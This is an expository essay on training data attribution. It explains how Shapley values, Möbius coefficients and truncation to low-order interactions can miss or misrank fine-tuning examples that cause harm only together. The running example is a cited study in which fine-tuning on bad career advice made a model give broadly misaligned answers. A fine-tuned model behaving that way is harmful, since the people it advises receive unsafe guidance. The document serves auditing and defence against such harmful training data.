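# Whether low-order Shapley attributions miss training examples that cause harm only in combination

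## Shapley values and Möbius coefficients for a fine-tuning dataset

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or a style. Sometimes the fine-tuned model behaves badly in unintended ways, and an auditor has to work out which training examples are responsible. Researchers call this training data attribution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example. Most methods give each example a single number. One well-founded choice is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Computing it exactly takes far too many training runs, so practical methods often ignore interactions among more than one, two or three examples. If some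 examples do harm only in combination, these methods may attribute the harm to the wrong examples.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, then asked it 44 questions about personal advice, worldview and safety. A second model graded about 45% of the answers as misaligned. This is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Because all the examples are bad advice, sorting good from bad doesn't help an auditor, who still needs to find out how much each example contributes.

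The usual procedure, which *Concept Influence* (2026) also follows, is to score every example, remove the highest-scoring ones, and retrain to see whether the behaviour fades. This makes good sense if each example causes harm separately. The result is much harder to predict if the harm requires several examples together, or if many examples could each have caused it alone.

### The dataset as a cooperative game

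Cooperative game theory can describe such cases. The players are the n training examples, and N is the full set. A coalition is any subset S of N. The value function v(S) is the amount of harmful behaviour that a model shows after fine-tuning on S alone. In the career-advice case, v(N) is about 0.45. The value of the empty set, v(∅), is the misalignment rate before any fine-tuning. It is close to zero in that case because the grader very rarely marks the original model's answers as misaligned. Where v(∅) is not zero, one can subtract it from the value of every coalition, as *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) suggests.

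The theory places few conditions on v. As *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) points out, the function need not be additive or even monotonic, so adding an example may lower or raise the harm. But v is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each requires a training run. For 5,900 examples, 2ⁿ has 1,777 digits. No auditor will ever see all of v, so the definitions below describe what an auditor would conclude if they could see it all.

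The score that takes the least computation is the leave-one-out effect of example i, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is how much v falls when one removes i from the full training set. Scoring every example this way requires only n + 1 values of v, but the scores can understate or overstate the harm. Suppose the dataset contains two near-copies of one very harmful example, either of which is enough to spoil the model. If one copy is removed, the other still does the damage, so both get a score of zero. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the opposite case, a game worth 1 if every player joins and 0 otherwise. Removing any single player reduces the value to 0, so every player's effect is 1. If a hundred training examples caused one unit of harm only when all were present, their scores would add up to 100.

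### The Shapley value and its axioms

Both failures come from looking at each example in just one setting, with all the others present. The Shapley value varies the setting. Put the n examples in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, and note how much v changes when example i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

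The fraction is the chance that exactly the examples in S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the examples before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders. Picking a size from 0 to n − 1 with equal chance, then a random set of that size from the other examples, and adding i gives the same weights. About half of the weight therefore falls on training sets less than half as large as the real one. An auditor who cares only about the model actually trained may find that odd, but this weighting gives the near-copies nonzero scores because each copy comes before the other in half of the orders.

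Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced the value in 1951 and published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He meant it to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, not to assign blame. The existing theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave no such figure for games where cooperation matters. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

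The case for this particular average, over the many others one could take, rests on four axioms. In the language of training examples they are:

- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if two examples have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
- Null player: an example that never changes v, whatever it joins, gets zero.
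- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley originally listed three, because his efficiency axiom also covered the null player. Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value* states that axiom as follows: if only the members of a coalition T ever affect v, they share exactly v(T) among them. When an example never affects v, the axiom applies both to the full set N and to N without that example. The two totals are equal, so the example gets zero.

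Two of the axioms are directly useful in an audit. By efficiency, exact Shapley values for the career-advice dataset would add up to about 0.45, so the average example would account for less than a hundredth of a percentage point of the misalignment rate. Additivity allows the auditor to work one question at a time. A misalignment rate over 44 questions, with the same number of answers to each, is the average of 44 separate rates, so an example's Shapley value for the overall rate is the average of its values for the individual questions.

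Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley values to training data and called the method Data Shapley. The players are training examples, or whole sources of data, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. They stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the dataset. An auditor uses the same setup but replaces the measure of performance with a measure of harm.

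Ghorbani and Zou's argument for the formula has a gap. They state that the null player, symmetry and additivity conditions fix the value up to a constant factor, but leave-one-out effects also satisfy all three. Adding the efficiency axiom singles out the Shapley value. Leave-one-out violates that axiom, as the hundred units of blame for one unit of harm show. The practical case for preferring the Shapley value is stronger. When Ghorbani and Zou looked for wrong labels by inspecting datasets from the least valuable example upwards, they found the errors early with Shapley values for all three models they tried, while leave-one-out did little better than random inspection for two of them.

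The four axioms describe a fair way to divide a total, which Ghorbani and Zou wanted partly so that people could be paid for their data. An auditor, however, wants to find the cause of a harm, and the axioms don't guarantee that deleting the examples with the highest values will remove most of the harm.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) estimates Shapley values for data sources by averaging over 64 randomly sampled orders, which is feasible when there are few sources and the test models are small. With 5,900 examples, a single order requires 5,900 fine-tuning runs. Research on language models has looked for shortcuts. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions one that carries values over from simpler models. Others avoid retraining altogether, including influence functions,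 which estimate an example's effect from gradients. Any shortcut leaves something out, and identifying what it omits requires a way to break v into parts.

### Möbius coefficients

Start with two examples, a and b, and take v(∅) to be zero. The part of their joint effect that neither produces alone is

$$m(\{a,b\})=v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})$$

If a and b are harmless separately but together raise the harm by 1, their coefficient is 1, which indicates synergy. If they are the near-copies from above, each enough to cause the harm alone, the coefficient is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. The coefficient is a property of the pair, so the order of the examples doesn't matter.

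For a larger set the same idea takes more bookkeeping, because one has to subtract what every smaller subset already accounts for. The Möbius coefficient of S is an alternating sum of v over all the subsets of S:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For three examples, m(S) is v of the triple, minus v of each pair, plus v of each single example, minus v(∅). *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) gives an equivalent formula that is often easier to compute by hand. In that formula, m(S) equals v(S) minus the coefficients of all proper subsets of S. Economists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi.

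Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S gives back v(S):

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T)$$

To see why, we replace each m(T) with its alternating sum and collect the terms that contain v(U), for a fixed U inside S. Each set T between U and S contributes one such term, with a plus sign if T has an even number of examples that are not in U and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If S has d examples that U lacks, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^d by the binomial theorem. This sum is 0 when d is at least 1 and 1 when d = 0. Since d = 0 only when U = S, only v(S) remains.

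Converting v to m thus loses no information. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, treat the coefficients as one of five interchangeable ways to write the same function. v can also be written as a polynomial in which each example has a variable that is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. v is then a weighted sum of products of these variables, and m(S) is the coefficient of the product for S. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) rely on this form in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, where the value of a coalition is the sum of the coefficients of the products whose variables all lie inside it.

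The Shapley value has a short expression in these terms. Consider first a very simple game, worth 1 if a coalition contains all of some set T and 0 otherwise. Add the examples in random order. The value jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment when the last member of T arrives, and each member of T is equally likely to be the last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/|T|. Examples outside T get zero. Now, any v with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such simple games, one for each non-empty T, multiplied by m(T). The Shapley formula is linear in v, so the values add up in the same way:

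$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

The members of each set split its coefficient equally, and an example's Shapley value is the total of its shares.

Suppose a game has three examples, a, b and c, and any two of them are enough to make the model harmful, while one alone does nothing. Then v is 0 for the empty set and for each single example, and 1 for each pair and for all three.

The Shapley values can be calculated from the six orders in which the three examples can be added. In each order, the second example changes the model from harmless to harmful, and the first and third have no effect. Example a comes second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6 = 1/3.

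The Möbius coefficient m is 0 for each single example and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for each pair. The coefficients of the three pairs sum to 3, but the full set produces only 1 unit of harm, so the triple's coefficient is 1 − 3 = −2. As a polynomial, the game is ab + ac + bc − 2abc. Example a belongs to two pairs and the triple, so its Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

The three examples together are exactly as harmful as two of them, so the coefficient of −2 does not mean that adding the third reduces the harm. The pair coefficients count the same harm three times, once for each pair, and the −2 removes the two extra counts. A set's coefficient is therefore rather little use for judging how much harm the set does without the coefficients of its smaller subsets.

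### Order and k-additive games

The order of an interaction is the number of examples in its set. In the last game, the pairs have interactions of order 2, and the triple has one of order 3. In the polynomial, order is the degree of the product.

A game is k-additive if every Möbius coefficient of order above k is zero. Michel Grabisch introduced the notion in 1997 for fuzzy measures, which are set functions for weighing criteria that overlap or reinforce one another. A 1-additive game is additive, so the harm of a training set is the sum of the harms of its members. *On the set of imputations induced by the k-additive core* (2011) also requires at least one non-zero coefficient of order exactly k, so that each game has only one k. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026), which Tiwary wrote with Grabisch, drops that requirement, so an additive game is also 2-additive. The looser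 definition is more convenient for asking what a low-order method can represent.

The attraction is the number of coefficients. A general game with v(∅) = 0 has 2ⁿ − 1 of them. A k-additive game has only as many as there are non-empty sets of at most k examples:

| Highest order kept | Number of coefficients | 10 examples | 5,900 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | n | 10 | 5,900 |
| k = 2 | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 | about 17.4 million |
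| k = 3 | n(n² + 5)/6 | 175 | about 34.2 billion |
| No limit | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 | a number with 1,777 digits |

Even k = 3 is infeasible for a dataset of ordinary size unless one groups the examples or assumes that most coefficients are zero, so in practice low-order methods use k = 1 or k = 2.

Whether a low order is good enough depends on the game. Pelegrina and colleagues argue that ignoring high orders is natural when the players are the input features behind a single prediction, and they cite work by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg that found almost no high-order interactions in that setting. Training examples instead affect a model through the whole course of training, so it would be rash to assume the finding holds for them too.

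### Four datasets with the same Shapley values

The following four games each have ten examples, and in each game the full dataset produces one unit of harm. They differ in how the examples combine.

In the additive game, each of the ten examples adds 1/10 to the harm, whatever else is in the training set. The second game produces the full unit of harm only when the training set contains all ten examples, the third when it contains at least one, and the fourth when it contains at least five. Otherwise, the harm in these three games is zero.

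In all four games, v depends only on how many examples the training set contains, so the ten examples are interchangeable. By symmetry their Shapley values are equal, and by efficiency they sum to 1, so each is 1/10. Averaging each example's marginal contribution over random orders gives the same answer. The example that increases v by 1 is the last to be added in the all-needed game, the first in the any-one game, and the fifth in the any-five game, and each example has a one in ten chance of being in any given position.

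The Möbius coefficients, on the other hand, have almost nothing in common:

| Game | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Removals that end the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/10 for each single example | 1/10 | 1/10 | 10 |
| All ten needed | 1 for the full set | 1 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Any one enough | 1 for every set of odd size, −1 for every set of even size | 0 | 1/10 | 10 |
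| Any five enough | 1, −5, 15, −35, 70 and −126 for each set of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 examples | 0 | 1/10 | 6 |

Each coefficient in the last row is the set's harm minus the coefficients of all its smaller subsets. A set of five has coefficient 1, because no smaller set does any harm. A set of six also has harm 1 but contains six sets of five, so its coefficient is 1 − 6 = −5. A set of seven contains 21 sets of five and seven sets of six, whose coefficients total 21 − 35 = −14, so its own coefficient must be 15 to bring the sum to 1. The coefficients continue to grow in size and alternate in sign. In the any-one game, they are nonzero at every order. Only the additive game is k-additive for any k below 10, so in the other three a method that stops at pairs or triples discards nonzero coefficients.

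The last column covers what an auditor would do next. An auditor who knows only that all ten exact Shapley values are 1/10 cannot tell these datasets apart, although they need very different remedies. If all ten examples are needed to cause the harm, deleting any one of them ends it. In the additive dataset, each deletion removes a tenth of the harm. In the any-five dataset, the auditor could delete five examples, retraining after each, and see no improvement, but deleting a sixth would end the harm.

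## Choosing the behaviour measure, the players and the baseline

The order of an interaction depends on the value function v, which the auditor chooses. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on data attribution, describes three steps: choose training data, run a learning algorithm on it, and evaluate the resulting model. The value function covers all three, so two auditors with the same 5,900 examples can face games of different order if one measures harm on another scale, groups the examples into documents, or trains longer on the smaller subsets.

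### Rates, scores and log-odds

In the career-advice study, Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each question. The grading model scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. An auditor could use the same answers to define v as the misalignment rate q, the average score, or the log-odds log(q/(1 − q)), which are zero when q is one half and have no upper or lower limit.

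Paulo and colleagues report that using the average score, or a slightly different threshold, gave qualitatively the same results. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also varied its threshold, and the absolute rates changed but the contrast between before and after fine-tuning held. But these checks compare one model with another. An interaction is a difference between differences, which is much more sensitive to the scale. Suppose three training examples each lower the score of some answer by 3, so that it goes from 9 to 6 to 3 to 0. If v is the score, the game is additive. If v instead counts answers that score below 3, it stays at 0 until all three examples are present, so only the triple has a non-zero Möbius coefficient.

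Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give a smoother example. The outcome depends only on r, the fraction of a special set A of training examples that is present:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(r-\beta)}}$$

The original example is an image classifier that classifies a test image correctly once it has been trained on enough similar ones. An auditor can read f as the probability of a harmful answer and A as the examples that make that answer more likely. The probability reaches one half when r = β, and α sets how steeply it rises.

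Their Lemma 4.2 takes β = 1/2 and lets α go to infinity, so that harm occurs exactly when more than half of A is present. They draw training sets at random, including each example with probability p above one half. The influence of a group A′ is the average fall in f when one deletes the group from such a set. For a group that makes up a constant fraction of A, the lemma states that

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{A'}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{(2(1-p))^{-(|A'|-1)}}{|A'|}\sum_{i\in A'}\mathrm{Inf}_i(f)$$

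Since 2(1 − p) is below 1, the factor in front of the sum grows exponentially with the size of the group. This happens because a typical training set contains far more than half of A, so deleting one example almost never has an effect, although deleting enough of them always does.

For example, suppose A has ten examples and p is 0.9. Deleting five of them leaves at most five, which is too few to cause the harm, so the group's influence equals the probability that the harm was present before the deletion, 0.998. Deleting a single example lowers f by 0.0067 on average, so the five separate influences add up to 0.033. The group's influence is about 30 times that sum, whereas the lemma's formula gives a ratio of at least 125. The lemma's proof uses approximations that suit a large A, so the lemma is more reliable as a statement about growth than as a bound for small sets.

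Corollary 4.3 shows that the problem disappears on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of f are α(r − β), so each member of A adds the same amount whatever else is present, and the influence of deleting a group is exactly the sum of its members' influences. (This requires a finite α, because a hard threshold has infinite log-odds.)

Some attribution research chooses outcome measures that linear models fit well. *Datamodels* (2022), which predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on, measures the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest incorrect one, rather than whether the model is right. *TRAK* (2023) uses log-odds partly because linear models approximate them well. Good linear fits in this literature are therefore weak evidence that a rate of harmful answers is additive.

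### Ten examples on two scales

With ten special examples, α = 10 and β = 1/2, the sigmoid's log-odds start at −5, and each example adds 1.

| Examples present | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm | Rise in probability from one more example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 8 | 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | – |

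On the log-odds scale the game is 1-additive, and each example's Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are both 1. On the probability scale the Shapley value is 9.9 points and the leave-one-out effect is 1.1 points. The probability is 0.7% with no examples, 1.8% with one and 4.7% with two, so the coefficient of a pair is 4.7 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0.7 = 1.8 points. The coefficients are non-zero at every order from one to nine, and the largest, about 28 points in absolute value, belong to sets of eight and nine examples.

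The sign of an interaction can also depend on the model's starting probability. If the model had begun at 50%, two of these examples together would have raised the probability to 88.1%, and either one alone would have raised it to 73.1%. Their interaction coefficient would have been −8.1 points, so the pair would look redundant, even though each example has the same effect on the log-odds as before.

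Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for decades. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction of two treatments on the additive scale by the same four-term sum as a pair's Möbius coefficient, and gives separate definitions for risk ratios and odds ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If the factors add a and b to a baseline risk c, their risk ratios multiply only when c(c + a + b) = (c + a)(c + b), which requires a or b to be zero. Whether a dataset contains interactions is therefore a well-defined question only once the auditor names a scale.

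*Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, warns that a change of scale can reverse an interaction's direction. Suppose two training examples each add 2 to log-odds of −5 but together add only 3.5, which makes them redundant on that scale. But they are synergistic in probability, which rises from 0.7% to 4.7% with either one and to 18.2% with both, 9.4 points more than if their separate effects added.

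The same review recommends absolute rates for public health and a multiplicative scale for its own question, which is about mechanism. An auditor's position is usually closer to public health, because auditors care about how many harmful answers people will receive. Log-odds are still useful for prediction, because one can fit an additive model to them and convert its prediction for a whole training set back into a rate. An individual score has no fixed equivalent as a change in rate, because one unit of log-odds in the table corresponds to anywhere from 1.1 to 23.1 points.

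### Where log-odds stop being additive

The sigmoid is an invented function, and real log-odds need not be linear in the number of examples. In experiments on small images, Saunshi and colleagues found that a linear model fitted the margin much worse for images near the decision boundary. The career-advice data are a clearer case, because Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the examples gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than the full dataset. The rate levels off near 45%, far below the 100% limit, so its log-odds level off too.

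Averaging the harmful-answer rate over prompts brings back curvature even when the training examples' effects on each prompt's log-odds are additive. Take two prompts with log-odds of −5 and 0, and training examples that each add 1 to both. The log-odds of the average rate rise by 0.57 with the first example and by 0.37 with the second. Statisticians call odds ratios noncollapsible for this reason, and *Making apples from oranges* stresses that the effect is not due to sampling error. The auditor could average the prompts' log-odds instead, but with ten answers per prompt, a prompt with no harmful answers has an estimated log-odds of minus infinity.

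### What counts as a player

The players can be groups of examples instead of single examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses groups. An interaction among r examples involves at most r groups, so grouping never raises the order of a game and often lowers it. If harm requires ten examples that come from two documents, the game has order 10 when the players are examples and order 2 when they are documents.

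One of their tasks requires a model to combine two arithmetic relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups of examples. If the model succeeds whenever it has at least one group for each relation, the game has order six. Merging the three groups for each relation into one would reduce the order to two.

Grouping examples also changes how the blame is divided. Suppose all ten examples are necessary, nine of them form one document, and the tenth is its own player. There are now two players, both necessary, so each gets half. The tenth example's share has risen from 1/10 to 1/2 with no change to the data or the model. Larger players can make it feasible to search for the examples responsible, but a document's score doesn't show which of its examples mattered.

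Any training example that is not a player stays in every training run as background. If an auditor scores only one of the ten necessary examples, the other nine are always present, so that one example's order-1 effect accounts for the entire harm.

### The empty set and the missing examples

The value v(∅) can come from the original model or from a model fine-tuned on background data alone. Heidari and colleagues use the fine-tuned model in their relation task, and in a smaller experiment they use the initial, untrained parameters for the empty coalition.

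The choice of baseline can create interactions. Suppose fine-tuning on any data raises the harm by δ, and the auditor takes v(∅) from the original model. Compared with a baseline that includes this effect, every Möbius coefficient of odd order rises by δ and every one of even order falls by δ. This is the any-one-enough pattern, because fine-tuning on any single example is enough to add δ. The Shapley values all rise by δ/n, so their ranking doesn't change.

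Leaving examples out also shortens training, unless the auditor repeats the remaining examples or replaces the omitted ones. Paulo and colleagues found that repetition made almost no difference when they removed a fifth of the data, but a large difference when they kept only 1%. Without repetition, 1% of the data was too little to cause much misalignment, but with repetition, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment rate seen with the full dataset. Shapley values give small training sets as much weight as large ones, so they depend on whether the auditor repeats or replaces examples.

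When the length of training is fixed, adding one player leaves less training for the others. In Heidari and colleagues' relation task, each batch of 512 examples contains 102 drawn from the selected groups, so the model trains on each relation less often as the pool of relations grows. This can make groups look redundant even if their content is unrelated.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used replacement, keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples while varying the proportions of bad and correct ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In such a design, a score compares a bad example with the good one that takes its place. Good examples are not neutral, since in the same study about 120 samples of secure code were enough to realign a model that insecure code had misaligned. The results also depended on the outcome measure. At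 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but an internal feature that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" was already more active.

### Random seeds

Training twice on the same subset with different random seeds gives two different models, because the seed determines the order of the data and often the initial weights. The differences can be large. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy did not drop with one seed, fell by 11% with another, and collapsed with a third.

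*Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) defines v in this situation either by fixing the random choices or by taking the expected value over them. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, similarly separates methods that estimate what would happen after reshuffling and retraining from methods that estimate how much each example contributed to one particular model.

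These definitions can give games of different order. Imagine that a run causes harm when it includes at least t of ten examples, and that t depends on the seed and is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. Every run is then a threshold game with high-order interactions. But averaged over seeds, a coalition of k examples causes harm with probability k/10, which is an additive game. An auditor who studies only the average would find no interactions, even though the model being audited came from a run that had them.

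Most studies nevertheless use the average, since scores from single runs are too unstable. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored 20 images in five runs that differed only in their seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values. Saunshi and colleagues suggest retraining 10 to 50 times per subset, and Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each filtered dataset. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to estimate the leave-one-out effects of just 50 examples. Within each of its 50 seeds, the full and reduced runs shared their initial weights and data order, which helps cancel the noise they have in common.

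Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters, estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40.

High-order coefficients are even harder to estimate, because a coefficient of order k combines 2^k values of v. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and the auditor averages R independent runs for each coalition, the coefficient's standard error is s√(2^k/R). With s at 5 points and R at 12, the standard error is 2.9 points for a pair and 46 points for a set of ten. Measuring the set of ten as precisely as the pair would take 256 times as many runs for each coalition.

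## What is lost when high-order Möbius terms are deleted

Measuring high-order coefficients takes a lot of computation. Möbius truncation avoids this by setting every coefficient of order above k to zero and computing Shapley values from the rest. This changes almost nothing for some datasets, but for others it removes all blame from the harmful examples or gives each of them a large negative score.

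### The size of the error

The exact Shapley value of example i is the sum of its shares, m(S)/|S|, over all sets S that contain it. The truncated score counts only the shares from sets with at most k members, so the difference is

$$\phi_i-\phi_i^{(k)}=\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|>k}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Adding up the truncated scores of all the examples gives a rough check. Each set with at most k members contributes |S| shares of m(S)/|S|, which come to m(S), and larger sets contribute nothing. Since v(N) − v(∅) is the sum of m(S) over all non-empty sets, the scores miss it by the sum of the deleted coefficients:

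$$v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i^{(k)}=\sum_{|S|>k}m(S)$$

The left side is easy to compute once the auditor has the scores, because v(N) and v(∅) come from the model under audit and the original model. A large gap proves that the truncation has failed. Individual scores can still be wrong when the gap is small, because the deleted coefficients can cancel in the total.

In a dataset of five examples, a, b, c, d and g, example g raises the harm by 0.4 whatever else is present. Examples a, b and c together add another 0.6 unless the dataset also contains d, a corrective example that cancels their joint effect. The non-zero Möbius coefficients are 0.4 for {g}, 0.6 for {a, b, c} and −0.6 for {a, b, c, d}, so the harm from the full dataset, v(N), is 0.4.

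Truncation at pairs keeps only the first of these coefficients. It gives g a score of 0.4 and the others zero, so the scores add up to exactly v(N). The exact Shapley values are 0.6/3 − 0.6/4 = 0.05 for each of a, b and c, and −0.15 for d. The truncated scores don't distinguish d from a, b and c, whose combined harm it cancels. An auditor who deleted d because its score was zero would raise the harm from 0.4 to 1.

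### Truncated scores for the ten-example games

In the additive game every coefficient has order 1, so truncation is exact at any k. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) gives the general rule that a model of order k introduces bias only if the game's order is higher than k. The other three ten-example games have order 10, and in each, every example's true Shapley value is 0.1.

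When the harm requires all ten examples, only the full set has a non-zero Möbius coefficient. Truncating at any order k below 10 deletes that coefficient, so every example scores zero even though the ten together cause one unit of harm.

When any one example is enough, a set of size s has coefficient +1 if s is odd and −1 if s is even. Example i belongs to C(9, s − 1) sets of size s, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and takes a share of 1/s from each. Because C(9, s − 1)/s equals C(10, s)/10, the truncated score is

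$$\phi_i^{(k)}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{k}(-1)^{s+1}\binom{10}{s}=\frac{1-(-1)^k\binom{9}{k}}{10}$$

The second step uses Pascal's rule, C(10, s) = C(9, s) + C(9, s − 1). Because the signs alternate, each term cancels part of the next, leaving only the 1 and the last C(9, k). The score is 1 at k = 1, −3.5 at k = 2 and 8.5 at k = 3.

When any five of the ten examples are enough to cause harm, all Möbius coefficients below order 5 are zero, so the scores are zero up to k = 4. At k = 5, each set of five has coefficient 1. Example i belongs to C(9, 4) = 126 of these sets and gets a fifth of each coefficient, so its score is 25.2. For higher k, the score adds C(10, s)/10 times the coefficient for each order s from 6 to k. The coefficients for orders 6 to 10 are −5, 15, −35, 70 and −126.

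| Highest order kept | All ten needed | Any one enough | Any five enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −8.3 | −79.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 100.2 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | −57.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 12.7 |
| 10 (exact) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Deleting high-order terms can therefore remove synergy from the scores completely, and when there is redundancy it can make scores hundreds of times too large and give them the wrong sign. Keeping one more order does not always reduce the error. In the any-one game, the error grows with each added order up to k = 4, and in the any-five game, the scores are more accurate at k = 1 than at k = 9.

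Truncation also distorts the ranking. Suppose each dataset contains an eleventh example that adds 0.05 to the harm regardless of what else is present. Its score is 0.05 at every k, half the true value of each of the other ten. But it ranks first in all three games when the terms are truncated at pairs, because the other examples then score 0, −3.5 and 0 respectively. An auditor who removed the highest-scoring example and retrained would therefore start with the least harmful one.

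To help explain the swings, suppose each of the other nine examples is independently in the training set with probability t, and let g(t) be the average rise in harm when example i joins. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that g(t) is a polynomial in which the coefficient of t^(s−1) is the sum of m(S) over the sets of size s that contain i. The average of g(t) over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, because the average of t^(s−1) is 1/s. Truncation at order k keeps only the terms up to t^(k−1), which replaces g(t) with its Taylor polynomial around t = 0, where the training set is empty.

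In the any-one game, example i matters only if the other nine are all absent, so g(t) = (1 − t)⁹, which falls from 1 to 0. Truncation at pairs replaces this curve with the line 1 − 9t, which matches it near t = 0 but falls to −8 at t = 1 and averages −3.5. Adding the next term, 36t², raises the value at t = 1 to 28. In the all-needed game, the curve is t⁹, and its Taylor polynomials at t = 0 of degree below nine are all zero.

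Physicists use the same expansion to split the energy of a group of particles into terms for pairs, triples and so on. *Non-Additivity of Microwave-Shielded Interactions between Dipolar Molecules* (2026) notes that the terms alternate in sign in lithium clusters and that the expansion converges slowly in bulk water. It also finds that, for four molecules in attractive configurations, an approximation built from triples still differs significantly from the full energy.

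### Why small training sets dominate

A Möbius coefficient of order s depends only on the values of v for sets of at most s examples. A score truncated at order k therefore depends only on models fine-tuned on k examples or fewer. At k = 1, it is the harm that appears after fine-tuning on example i alone. For the 5,900 career-advice examples, truncating at pairs would score each example using models fine-tuned on one or two pieces of bad advice, and would leave out the model the auditor is worried about, which was fine-tuned on all 5,900.

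Paulo and colleagues' results for 1% and 5% of that dataset make this look unpromising. If harm is nearly absent at 59 examples (without repetition) and has levelled off by 295, the dataset resembles the any-five game more than the additive one, and training models on one or two examples would reveal almost nothing about it.

Measurement error makes matters worse. Taking v(∅) as zero, the pair-truncated score is

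$$\phi_i^{(2)}=v(\{i\})+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}\bigl[v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})\bigr]$$

In the truncated formula, v({i}) appears once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/2, so its total weight is (3 − n)/2. In the exact Shapley formula, its weight is 1/n. With more than three examples, the truncated weight is negative, so extra harm from training on i alone lowers i's score if the pair values stay the same.

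With 5,900 examples, the misalignment rate of a model fine-tuned on example i alone has a weight of about −2,950 in the score of i. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes such a model and collects ten answers to each of the 44 questions. One extra misaligned answer among the 440 would lower the score of i by 6.7, about fifteen times the misalignment rate of the fully trained model. Averaging over many runs would reduce such errors, but the auditor would need to do this for each of the 17.4 million pairs and single examples.

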